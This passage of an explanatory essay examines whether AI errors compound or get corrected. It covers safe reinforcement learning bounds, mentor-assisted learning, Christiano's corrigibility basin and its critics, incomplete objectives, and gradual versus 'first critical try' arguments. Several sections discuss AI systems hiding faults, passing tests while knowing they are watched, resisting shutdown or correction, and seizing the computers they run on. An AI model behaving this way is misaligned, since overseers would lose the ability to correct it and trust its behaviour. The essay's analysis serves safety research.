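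*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) reports these swings in simulations of a small random problem with five states and five actions, where earning reward conflicted with staying within the limit. The standard algorithm kept violating the limit as the episodes went on, although it scored better than the paper's algorithm when episodes under the limit could offset violations. Changing the standard algorithm's learning rate altered the speed of the swings but not their size. The paper's algorithm continually pulls the penalty for violations towards zero and rewards the learner for keeping its choices varied. This damps the swings, and the learner settles on a policy close to the best safe one.

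They proved that total violations, counted without cancellation, grow no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. Ignoring constants, that is 380,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for a limit of $\sqrt{K}$. Their simulations did better than the limit they proved. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had already reached about $\sqrt{K}$ without cancellation, using a method that takes much more computation.

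Even under a limit without cancellation, the learner is safe in most episodes but not all. Müller and colleagues point out that a learner that starts with no knowledge can't identify an action as unsafe until it has tried it at least once.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, avoid this first violation by giving the learner a policy already known to stay below the limit by some margin. The learner uses this policy until it has enough data to assess others, then chooses only policies that would stay within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate. With high probability, it stays within the limit in every episode. The learner gives up some reward as a result, and halving the safe policy's margin doubles the main term in the bound on this loss, or regret.

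Liu and colleagues use "zero" to refer to expected cost. If the limit is an average of one accident per 100 episodes, a policy that averages 0.9 counts as having no violations, although it will cause about nine accidents in 1,000 episodes. Their "bounded" result applies when no safe policy is known in advance. They prove that the total violation stays below a fixed bound however many episodes there are, but they let episodes under the limit offset episodes over it before taking the total. The factory that alternated between 5 and 15 tonnes would score zero on this measure after every second day, so a system can meet their bound and still fail the bounded-error standard.

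Rewards can also cancel, because a learner that breaks a limit may earn more than the best safe policy, and this surplus can hide poor results elsewhere. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that the amount hidden is at most the total violation divided by a safety margin. If violations total 50 and the margin is 0.1, the surplus can hide up to 500 in losses. Overseers therefore need to see the violations separately to interpret a good average reward.

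### Average hazard and total hazard

In all of these problems the learner gets another episode. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show what changes when it does not. An agent has to choose between two actions. One leads to a high reward at every later step and the other to a low reward, and nothing indicates which is which.

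If the rewards are 1 and 0, the expected regret of an agent that guesses is about $T/2$. Its expected regret per step therefore stays near one half however large $T$ becomes, and no learning algorithm can do better without further information. Some definitions of regret hide this because they compare the agent with the best policy available from its current state. In Hell all actions are equally bad, so by that definition an agent there makes no further mistakes.

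With catastrophes, what matters is the chance of getting through the whole period without one. Let $h_t$ be the hazard rate in period $t$, meaning the probability of catastrophe in that period if none has happened before. The probability of surviving to the end of period $T$, counting from period 2, is

$$S_T = (1-h_2)(1-h_3)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

Suppose $h_t = 1/t$. The hazard is 50% in period 2, 33% in period 3 and only 0.1% in period 1,000. (The example starts at period 2 because a hazard of $1/1$ would make catastrophe certain at once.) Then

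$$S_T = \frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{T-1}{T} = \frac1T$$

since each numerator cancels the denominator before it. Survival becomes less and less likely and tends to zero, even though the hazard itself keeps shrinking.

If $h_t = 1/t^2$ instead, each factor is $\frac{(t-1)(t+1)}{t^2}$, and nearly everything cancels again:

$$S_T = \frac{T+1}{2T}$$

This tends to one half. Most of the danger comes early, and a system that gets through the first ten periods will probably survive indefinitely. The table adds a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 for comparison:

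| Hazard rate in period $t$ | Survival to period 10 | To period 100 | To period 10,000 | Average hazard by period 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.088% |
| $1/t^2$ | 55% | 50.5% | just over 50% | 0.006% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% | 0.01% |

The average hazard tends to zero for both $1/t$ and $1/t^2$, but catastrophe is eventually certain only with $1/t$. With the constant hazard, the probability of survival falls by the same proportion each period and also tends to zero, even though this hazard looks the safest for the first 100 periods.

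Whether long-run survival is possible depends on the total hazard, $H = h_2 + h_3 + \dots + h_T$. For any sequence of hazard rates,

$$1 - H \;\le\; S_T \;\le\; e^{-H}$$

If the total hazard $H$ grows without limit, as it does for hazards of $1/t$, $e^{-H}$ tends to zero and so does the probability of survival. There is still some chance of surviving forever if the total is finite and no single hazard is 100%.

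A $\sqrt{T}$ limit is therefore good enough for refunds but not for catastrophes. Suppose the total hazard after $T$ periods is $0.01\sqrt{T}$. The average hazard shrinks towards zero, but the total keeps growing. It reaches 1 after 10,000 periods, when the chance of survival is at most 37%, and 10 after a million, when the chance is at most 0.005%.

How fast the hazard falls can matter more than where it starts. A hazard of 0.5% in the first year that halves every year adds up to 1%, so the chance of never having a catastrophe is at least 99%. If the same hazard halves only once every ten years, the total is 10% and the chance is about 90%. If it never falls, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 61% over a century and 8% over 500 years.

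### Learning when a mistake may be final

An agent that cannot learn by trial and error needs another source of information. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), that source is a mentor, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, or 1 minus the hazard rate. The agent never sees this payoff, because in real life people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

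Multiplying the payoffs gives the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. If $m_t$ is the mentor's payoff in round $t$ and $p_t$ is the agent's, regret is the difference between their chances of survival:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Plaut and colleagues require this total regret to go to zero as $T$ grows. They also require the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero, since an agent that always asked would match the mentor without learning anything.

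They first prove that no algorithm can do both in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, in some cases the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

Their proof builds such a case, and the following numbers show how it works. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 20,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss has determined which of two actions is completely safe. The other action's hazard rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 40,000 in the middle, with an average of 1 in 80,000. An agent that runs for a million rounds and asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 19,000, so it chooses the wrong action in about 475,000 rounds. Its total hazard is about 5.9, and its chance of survival is about 0.3%. No single mistake has a hazard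 above 1 in 40,000, so the danger comes from the number of mistakes.

Their positive result gives an algorithm that meets both requirements under three main assumptions. One is a mentor whose policy stays fixed.

Another is local generalisation, which means an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's answer from another situation can raise the hazard by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations. In an example from the 2025 paper, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, size alone would be a poor measure of similarity.

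The remaining assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could learn if no mistake were fatal. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough to make a class learnable in this sense, because it limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. Some very simple classes fail this condition, such as rules of the form "operate if the tumour is larger than some size", because an adversary can keep choosing sizes closer and closer to the threshold. Such a class can still qualify under a weaker condition, a finite VC dimension, if the situations arrive at random and do not cluster too tightly.

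The algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method, which chooses among policies according to how well they have predicted the mentor's answers. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the risk from each mistake. If the agent makes 1,000 mistakes, and none raises the probability of catastrophe by more than one in a million, together they raise it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

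Total regret can be lower for a longer run, even though risk can only add up during a run, because the designer chooses the settings for a planned number of rounds. An agent set up for a longer run has to ask about situations that are only slightly unfamiliar, so each mistake it still makes is less dangerous.

This approach requires many questions. If a single number describes each situation, the limit on questions over $T$ rounds is about $T^{5/6}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 100,000 questions in a million rounds, or 10% of rounds, and the percentage falls to 1% only after a trillion rounds.

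Without local generalisation, any departure from the mentor's choice might be fatal, so the agent would need zero error. Plaut and colleagues also prove that this is impossible, even when the policy class has a finite VC dimension and situations arrive at random. In their model, an agent can make errors and still avoid catastrophe, as long as it makes them in familiar situations, where they carry little risk.

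This first model concerns only safety, and an agent could satisfy it without doing anything useful. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues add rewards in environments where some actions are irreversible, nobody resets the agent and there may be infinitely many situations. They compare an agent and a mentor who start from the same place, so an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has a regret of $T-1$. In their central step, they prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe as well as the mentor does, in every environment that meets the assumptions, also earns nearly as much reward. Its regret in reward is at most $T+1$ times the limit on its regret in safety. For example, if mistakes add at most 0.1 percentage points to the probability of disaster over a million steps, the expected loss of reward is at most about 1,000 steps' worth.

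Total regret in reward therefore still grows, but more slowly than $T$, so average regret goes to zero. This is enough because a small loss of reward can be repaired. The proof applies the stricter requirement only to catastrophes, where the harm is irreversible.

These results are theorems about idealised agents, and Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The limit on average regret falls extremely slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With ten numbers, halving it takes about 4 million times as many steps, again ignoring logarithms. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and reliably recognising unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem in machine learning. An agent that mistook a new danger for a familiar case would not ask for help.

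The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 per period, an agent with no regret still has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 periods. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a task if no such mentor exists.

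## Whether an AI system corrects or amplifies its own errors

An agent that asks a mentor for help accepts every answer because its designers programmed it to. Developers of AI models have to train this disposition, and training can fail to produce it. A model that helps its overseers find its faults should have fewer of them after each round of correction, while one that hides its faults may end up with more. A system can meet the bounded-error standard only if it and its overseers together remove errors faster than new ones arise.

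### Christiano's basin of attraction

Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that a roughly corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible. He uses the word broadly, for a system that turns off when told to, helps people find out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in control of their resources.

Christiano considers what happens when an AI system helps to build its successor. Most agents would want the successor to share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead wants the successor to share the overseer's preferences. It may be mistaken about what those are, but it can still tell that the overseer would want the mistakes fixed. For example, an assistant that wrongly believes its user likes early meetings can know that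 the user would want this belief corrected. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that an agent that starts close enough to being corrigible will end up in an acceptable place.

An agent's reason for accepting correction affects whether it will keep doing so. Christiano describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it stop when somebody presses the off button. He contrasts it with an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with the overseer. If those goals differed even slightly, the second agent and its overseer would become adversaries, and the agent would no longer have a reason to accept correction.

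A simple model shows what the argument needs. Let $x_n$ be the size of an agent's faults after $n$ rounds of correction, and $w$ the new faults that each round introduces. Suppose that the agent with the fewest faults is the most helpful in removing them, so that the share carried over to the next round is $0.5 + x_n$:

$$x_{n+1} = (0.5 + x_n)\,x_n + w$$

With no new faults, an agent that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.36, 0.31 and 0.25, and on towards zero. An agent that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.66, 0.77 and 0.97, and keeps getting worse. New faults make the basin smaller:

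| New faults per round | Starting faults from which the agent recovers | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | below about 0.36 | about 0.14 |
| 0.07 | none | nowhere, as its faults grow without limit |

In the bottom row, even an agent that starts with no faults eventually leaves the basin, although it would have removed half of any small fault by itself. So a basin can exist and still be too small to help. Christiano gives no numbers for the basin's width or the rate of new faults, and he calls his argument "not at all formal".

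### Objections to the basin

Christiano's case relies on corrigible behaviour being easy to learn. A system does not need an accurate model of a person to predict that the person wants the off button to work and does not want to be lied to. If the system is considering an action because it would mislead the user, the system should easily predict that the user would object. Better predictors make fewer mistakes about this, so he expects corrigible behaviour to be easier for more capable systems, and developers to see the evidence long in advance.

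Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and introduced corrigibility as a problem for AI, agrees that corrigibility may have a simple core. But he considers deference unnatural for a mind that plans, and doubts that a system would find the core by learning from human-labelled examples. He would not rely on this core principle unless people could write it down and check it themselves. Otherwise, a system that seemed corrigible while less capable than people might reconsider the principle once it became more intelligent and start to behave in extreme ways. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the system reasons and would not be a statement for it to reconsider.

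This reply depends on how developers build future systems. Also, a system that perfectly predicts what its overseer would object to could use the prediction to hide those actions rather than avoid them. Christiano's argument works if training has produced an agent that acts on predicted approval, and Yudkowsky doubts that it would.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an essay that defends MIRI's pessimism, grants that people are basically right to be wary of such confidence about something that has never happened. A reader's comment under the essay offers some evidence against that pessimism, quoting an account of tests in which AI models stopped resisting shutdown once the testers told them it was all right, even when the testers added that they would delete the model afterwards. This shows that the models follow such an instruction, which is part of what Christiano's argument needs,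 but it is little evidence of how a system with more to gain from resisting would behave.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that many partially learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further updates. For example, a coding model may have learned to write fast programs but not yet secure ones. An update that teaches it security would make its programs slower, which is a loss by its current goal. A common remedy is to give the system a myopic goal, which looks at most one step ahead, but this usually makes it perform worse. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to rewrite nearly any goal so that the agent accepts updates without performing worse. The agent predicts the reward it would earn if it could prevent updates without penalty, and the new goal is based on that prediction. Since the agent earns the same reward whether or not it accepts updates, it gains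 nothing by resisting them. The method still requires training to instil the rewritten goal correctly.

The overseer can also be the weak point. Christiano plans to supervise very capable systems by "amplification", which breaks a hard task into many small questions that a person, or a model trained on a person's answers, can handle. Wei Dai, a researcher and frequent critic of the plan, asks in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* whether an overseer limited to small questions would still understand corrigibility. Someone who sees an ambiguous sentence without its context may not notice the ambiguity. In an objection that MIRI published, Yudkowsky says he can find no concrete version of the plan in which all the parts work at once. He thinks that whenever Christiano resolves one difficulty, he makes another worse.

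Dai returned to the overseer in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). People may be wrong about their own values. They may overweight the ideology of their time, or choose advisers who flatter them. A corrigible AI that faithfully learns these mistaken preferences would seem faultless to its overseer. Concluding that the result is safe requires assuming that people's values also correct themselves over time. But that self-correction would help any approach that gets human values roughly right, so corrigibility would lose much of its special advantage.

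One reply in the discussion is that a careful process could find and remove mistakes in its own reasoning faster than it adds new ones, because people are wrong less often about general principles of thinking than about particular values. Another is that distorted values are a tolerable defect unless they become permanent, and that corrigibility leaves people free to change their minds. Dai doubts both replies. He estimated that at most three people worked full-time on these questions in relation to AI, and he thinks an overseer who does not want to hear counterarguments could use a perfectly obedient system to make bad values permanent. His objection concerns the specification, so a system could meet the bounded-error standard without resolving it.

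People also disagree about how often small changes have large effects. Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, and says that designers have to make sure the likely ones do not. Sceptics point out that a system can drift in many ways. If it can change in a million independent directions and each has a 99.999% chance of being self-correcting, the chance that all of them are self-correcting is about 0.005%. Defenders answer that the directions are not independent, and that training moves a system along only a few of them. Nobody has the measurements that either argument needs. A system that almost always accepts correction may also be further from always accepting it than its behaviour suggests, because removing its last faults might require an entirely different design.

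The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen makes a more practical criticism in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Engineers can fix only the faults they can see. A system might have 100 faults, of which tests can reveal 80. If each round of testing removes half of the remaining visible faults, fewer than one is left on average after seven rounds, and the system passes nearly every test. The other 20 faults all remain, and for them the share carried over is 1, however well the rest of the process works.

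Gillen thinks an honest and helpful AI improves on this only a little. It can report the faults it notices, but like its developers, it has to guess which of its habits will fail under new conditions. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour from a model is to train against examples of it, but afterwards nobody knows whether the training removed the cause or only taught the model to pass the test. Gillen reports some success in persuading Max Harms, who had based his own plan for safe AI on the idea of a basin.

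### When the objective leaves something out

If a system pursues an objective that omits something people value, it can make things steadily worse without resisting anyone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that under certain conditions the damage has no limit.

In their model, people want more of each of $L$ features of the world but can write only some of those features into the system's objective. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The system then improves its score on this objective until it gets as close as it can to the best attainable score.

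Here is a case with two features. A video site's owners value watch time, $a$, and the well-being of viewers, $b$, which is negative when the site does harm. The two compete, so that $a + b$ can be at most 4, and the true value is

$$U = 2 - e^{-a} - e^{-b}$$

Each extra unit of watch time adds less value than the one before, and each unit of well-being lost does more harm than the one before. The site starts with no watch time and a well-being of 4, and its AI system is instructed only to increase watch time.

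| Watch time | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 6 | −2 | −5.4 |
| 10 | −6 | −401 |

At first the system does what its owners hoped, because the first units of watch time are worth far more than the well-being they use up. When watch time and well-being are both at two units, the gain and the loss are equal. After that, each further gain in watch time is worth less than the well-being it uses up. The system's own score does not reflect this, because it rises by the same amount with each step.

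The theorem covers any method of optimisation and any continuous objective that rewards more of the features it includes and leaves out at least one. The first of its two conditions is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible to reach or worse than any given level (mathematically, the set of attainable states with at least a given value must be compact). Diminishing returns of the kind in the example meet this condition. A true value of $a + b$ would not, because the site could trade well-being for watch time forever and the total would stay at 4. The second condition is that some omitted feature can fall far enough. If viewers' well-being could never drop below −2, the true value would never drop below about −5.4.

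"Without limit" therefore describes the model. In reality most things can get only so bad, though the worst case may be very bad. For human life it is extinction, which for practical purposes is no better than a loss without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the objective contains only two of these, whichever two they are, the true value rises, levels off and then falls quickly.

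They then let people change the objective at regular intervals. This alone does not prevent losses, because a system could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in watch time before anyone reacts. The only plan certain to avoid a loss from such a system is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices a feature left out of its objective only as far as this serves the objective. People can then choose the features that matter most at the moment, let the system improve those for a while, and choose again. As long as the world does not change too much between updates, every step makes things better, until a small improvement in any of the most important features would be worth about the same.

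If the video site's system shifts one unit between reviews, it reaches the best point after two steps, and the owners can stop it there. If it shifts five units before the first review, the true value is already −0.7, worse than at the start. People therefore have to be able to correct a system quickly relative to how fast it changes the world.

Combining updates with a restriction on side effects gives the best result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the world approaches the best attainable state if the system leaves every omitted feature exactly as it was and people repeatedly ask it to trade the feature that matters least at the margin for the one that matters most. They acknowledge that such a restriction is hard to build, since nobody can list all the features it should protect.

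So an incomplete objective is an error that compounds if people leave it in place and shrinks if they keep revising it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw the same lesson from economics. Businesses know that no contract can cover every event, so they often sign an incomplete one and plan to renegotiate. They argue that perfect specification is routinely impossible for AI too, and that designers should plan for a lasting gap between what people want and what the system pursues. But an employer can renegotiate only with someone who is willing to, and people can revise an objective only if the system does not prevent it. The theorem about updates therefore assumes the corrigibility that Christiano hopes to get from training.

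### Many rounds of self-modification

An AI system that rewrites itself, or designs its successors, might go through a very large number of versions. Yudkowsky's condition is that the cumulative probability of failure across all versions must be low and bounded. If each new version has the same independent chance of failure, however small, the system cannot meet this condition, because the cumulative probability approaches 1 as the number of versions grows.

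The assumption of independence matters here. Suppose the same checker must approve every change and has a 1% chance of being unsound. If a sound checker never lets a bad change through, the total risk is at most 1%, however many rounds there are. All the danger comes from a possible flaw in the checker, which people can examine before the first round. A proof can give this kind of protection if its model of the world is right.

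Correcting errors can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe and still leave it high over many rounds. Suppose that 1% of new versions have a serious flaw. In each round, overseers have a 50% chance of repairing a flawed version, and there is a 0.1% chance that it does irreparable harm first. About one flaw in 500 then ends in catastrophe, so the risk is roughly 1 in 50,000 per round. Without repair, every flaw would eventually end in catastrophe. Even with repair, the chance of catastrophe over 50,000 rounds is about 63%.

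To meet Yudkowsky's condition, the correcting process has to improve as well. If each version helps its overseers enough to halve the chance that the next is flawed, the chances of a flaw add up to only 2% across all versions, and the chance of catastrophe over all time is about 1 in 25,000. This is the hopeful version of Christiano's basin, in which each corrigible system helps build a more corrigible one. If each version is instead slightly harder to inspect than the last, the risk grows with each version instead of shrinking.

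### Is perpetual control impossible?

Yampolskiy has compared making such systems safe to building a perpetual motion machine. Software that keeps learning and rewriting itself would need what he calls a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that every new version is as safe as the one before. Others have extended the comparison, arguing that a learning machine keeps moving into new states and that only a tiny fraction of the paths open to it are safe for people. They conclude that, given enough time, it will leave the safe paths, and that no control mechanism people build in at the start can prevent this.

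*Limits to Control* defines the terms a proof would need. A system is "fully autonomous" if it keeps learning and maintaining itself without people or any other organic life. It is safe if the surrounding conditions stay within the range that people need to survive. To control it, people would have to detect, model and then correct its effects. A "fundamental limit" comes from physics or the transmission of information rather than from practical difficulty. "Long term" means forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice.

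The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it looks. A perpetual motion machine fails because it gets no energy from outside. A clock that somebody winds every day breaks no law of physics, and the boat with a working autopilot stays within 10 metres of its line however long the wind blows. Although most directions are bad, a system won't necessarily end up taking one of them if something keeps pushing it back. A human body, for example, can hold its temperature within a few degrees for eighty years, although nearly every other temperature would kill it.

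The argument would succeed if the system could reach a state that is deadly and impossible to correct, and if the chance of reaching it did not shrink quickly enough. *Limits to Control* includes the first condition in its definition of an uncontrollable process, but a definition can't show that any real system fits it. The conclusion also depends on which meaning of "long term" is used. Over infinite time, even a constant risk from asteroids is eventually fatal, but over 500 years, a hazard of one in a million per year adds up to only 0.05%. A claim that control must fail within 500 years therefore needs an estimate of the hazard.

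It follows that people can never finish correcting the system, and must keep correcting it at least as fast as it changes. This is demanding, because an AI system may change faster than people can understand it and may affect the world in ways they don't measure. The need for continual correction is also a reason against building fully autonomous systems, meaning ones that can maintain themselves indefinitely. When a system depends on people for power, replacement parts and permission, they can use that dependence to correct it.

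### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that correction will fail when people need it most. At some level of capability, a misaligned system could permanently prevent people from correcting it, for instance by taking control of the computers it runs on and then of everything else. People can learn from failures below that level, but a failure above it would be permanent, so alignment has to work on the "first critical try".

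The argument requires that success below the dangerous level be a poor guide to success above it. If systems behaved the same way above and below that level, developers could do all their learning below it, where mistakes do little harm. The argument allows failed attempts before systems reach the dangerous level and any number of harmless mistakes afterwards.

Gillen explains why they might not with the example of a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, though the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder will soon fix the leaks and the drag, but must then work out how the ocean differs from the lake and make every part strong enough for stresses that no lake can produce. Shipbuilders can do this because they have a theory of waves and materials and can test each part separately.

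According to Gillen, developers have neither advantage. They test a model while it has little power and has not thought much about itself. The equivalent of the storm is the same system after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and examined its own motives. He lists faults in people that such a change could expose. Someone may have an ambition that they never think about until it becomes achievable. Someone else may behave well out of habit until they examine the habit, or may defer to an imagined mentor only while the mentor seems to know more than they do.

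Gradualists reply that no single leap is needed. Developers can increase a system's capability and freedom in small steps, test and retrain it throughout, and read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Small steps also create a period in which a system is capable enough to help with safety research but too weak to take over. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith takes the worry about strange motives seriously but is less worried than Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, especially about systems of intermediate capability. He thinks humans are most directly responsible for aligning those systems, since they could help make later ones safe.

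Gillen answers that smaller steps do not produce better evidence. If a superhuman system discovers that it would rather not accept correction, it will probably also know when people are testing it, and it can pass the tests. Reading the system's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because most of these faults will not appear there before the conditions change. When worrying thoughts do appear, he expects developers to train the model until the thoughts disappear, whether or not the cause is gone.

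A reader of Gillen's essay asked why there could not be a middle ground, with the system noticing that it is starting to go wrong and telling its overseers. Gillen conceded that this could happen when the change is gradual, but he thinks most such discoveries come suddenly. He says people usually stop endorsing a habit all at once. The reader replied that they often take years to break the habit afterwards, and that people who lose their religion tend to do so in stages. Gillen accepted the religious comparison, likening developers to a pastor who tries to catch each doubt in time, and added that this sometimes works.

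Suppose developers take 20 steps from a harmless system to a dangerous one, and the test at each step has a 30% chance of detecting a misaligned system. If the chances are independent, developers will detect it at least once with a probability of 99.9%. But if the same skill at hiding protects the system at every step, the probability may stay near 30%. Gradualists therefore need at least some of the tests to fail for different reasons, for example because one examines behaviour and another examines the model's internal workings.

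Gillen concludes that the gradual path is "near guaranteed to fail" after imagining designs that would pass every available test and go wrong later, and roughly guessing how likely each one is. He admits that someone who searches for faults this way may find too many implausible ones, and that someone who starts from the intended design may overlook real ones. Such an estimate can justify concern and more research, but "near guaranteed" is a stronger claim than the method can support. He also grants that better tests and better tools for reading models raise the chance of success, though he expects the gains to run out early.

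On Gillen's account of Yudkowsky's original idea, designers have to get only one property right in advance, which is that the system understands it may be flawed and so does not resist repair. They can then improve everything else by trial and error. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* also calls for agents that can tolerate errors by their programmers, and warns that systems smarter than people would by default have incentives to deceive them. On this view, the system's acceptance of correction must meet a zero-error standard, and bounded error is enough for the rest. Christiano thinks even acceptance of correction can start out imperfect, since he expects a rough version of corrigibility to improve itself.

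### Correction or prohibition

*Error-Correction for AI Safety*, by Aliman, Elands and colleagues, recommends corrective methods "instead of prohibitive" ones as the common basis for AI safety. Prohibition is the obvious alternative if the first critical try cannot be made safe. Yampolskiy co-wrote the paper, although he argues elsewhere that nobody can control a superintelligence.

They give most weight to people who build harmful AI on purpose, such as criminals who use it for fraud or to fly armed drones. Nobody can predict what such people will invent, so no list of forbidden designs can be complete. Precautions therefore need a second part that responds to errors, attacks and malicious designs after they occur. The two parts form a feedback loop that includes institutions as well as machines and depends on working courts and governments.

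Aliman and colleagues think the usual kind of control would fail for hypothetical systems that can imagine alternatives to their own actions, because the behaviour of such systems would depend on knowledge they had not yet created. They suggest setting up international response teams and granting the systems moral status, in the hope that people and machines would come to correct each other's values. They call it a paradox that the systems that understand people best would be the hardest to control, while those that are easy to control would understand too little of human morality.

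Aliman and colleagues make a convincing case for correction where the harm leaves someone able to respond. A law against fraud doesn't stop every fraudster, so a bank still needs a way to freeze accounts and return money. The case is much less convincing for a system that could disable the response team. They accept that even AI without intentions of its own could lead to existential risks, and a reactive measure that fails against one of those can't be tried again. Some of their proposals are preventive or prohibitive, including teams that look for weaknesses in advance and legal penalties for attacking advanced systems. A ban works only while everyone who could build the forbidden system obeys it, so governments that adopt one still need a plan for the first violation.

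## Evidence on whether errors accumulate in present AI systems

Whether errors accumulate in an AI system depends on how much of each error carries over to later steps, which researchers can measure in current systems. Some theory is also relevant, because the best-known proof that small errors can compound is about imitation, and developers first train language models to imitate human writing.

### Learning by imitation

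Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of an expert driver. The recordings mostly show the car in the middle of the lane, because the expert keeps it there. If the program makes a mistake and the car drifts towards the verge, the program has few examples of what to do there and is more likely to make another mistake.

Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the program makes a mistake in the situations the expert gets into. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $J$ the expected total cost, where each step costs at most 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell:

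$$J(\text{program}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the program can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and the other because that mistake can spoil every remaining step.

In some problems, the number of mistakes does grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it. Suppose the program is wrong 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous item. If it has to use its own previous output, the formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps and about 475 in 1,000.

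The limit is much lower if mistakes are easy to recover from. Let $u$ be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the program itself gets into. A driver who can bring the car back to its lane within seconds makes $u$ small. If the car is in a ditch, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the limit is no better than before. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and $u = 5$, the two limits are:

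| Steps | Extra cost if one mistake can spoil the rest ($T^2\epsilon$) | Extra cost if recovery is quick ($uT\epsilon$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 |

The limit $1/(1-a)$ from the boat's equation corresponds to $u$, because it is also the total that a single one-metre error adds up to over all later steps.

To get a low error rate in the situations its own driving leads to, the program has to practise in them. Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The program learns from the expert's recordings and then drives by itself. For every situation the program reached, the expert gives the right action, and the program trains again on all the examples collected so far. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and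 at playing Super Mario Bros. But it needs an expert throughout, and the program makes real mistakes while it collects examples, which matters more on a road than in a game.

Researchers used to conclude that plain imitation scales badly with the length of a task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this is too pessimistic. Their learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises it for giving a low probability to what the expert did. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner has to pick the expert's policy out of $N$ candidates, each of which applies one rule at every step. After $n$ demonstrations, the learner's expected shortfall is at most about

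$$\frac{R \log N}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward the task can pay. The length of the task does not appear. If the task pays a single reward at the end, a longer task is no harder to imitate. If every step can pay a reward of up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length, as it does with DAgger.

The older argument multiplied two worst cases, that errors are spread over nearly all long runs and that each error ruins the rest of its run, but these need not occur together. The kind of learner Foster and colleagues describe goes wrong in only a small share of runs, about $(\log N)/n$, where $N$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With a million policies and 10,000 demonstrations, that share is about 0.14%, ignoring constants, however long the runs are. In simulations of a walking robot and an Atari game, the gap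 between learner and expert did not grow with the length of the task. Results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

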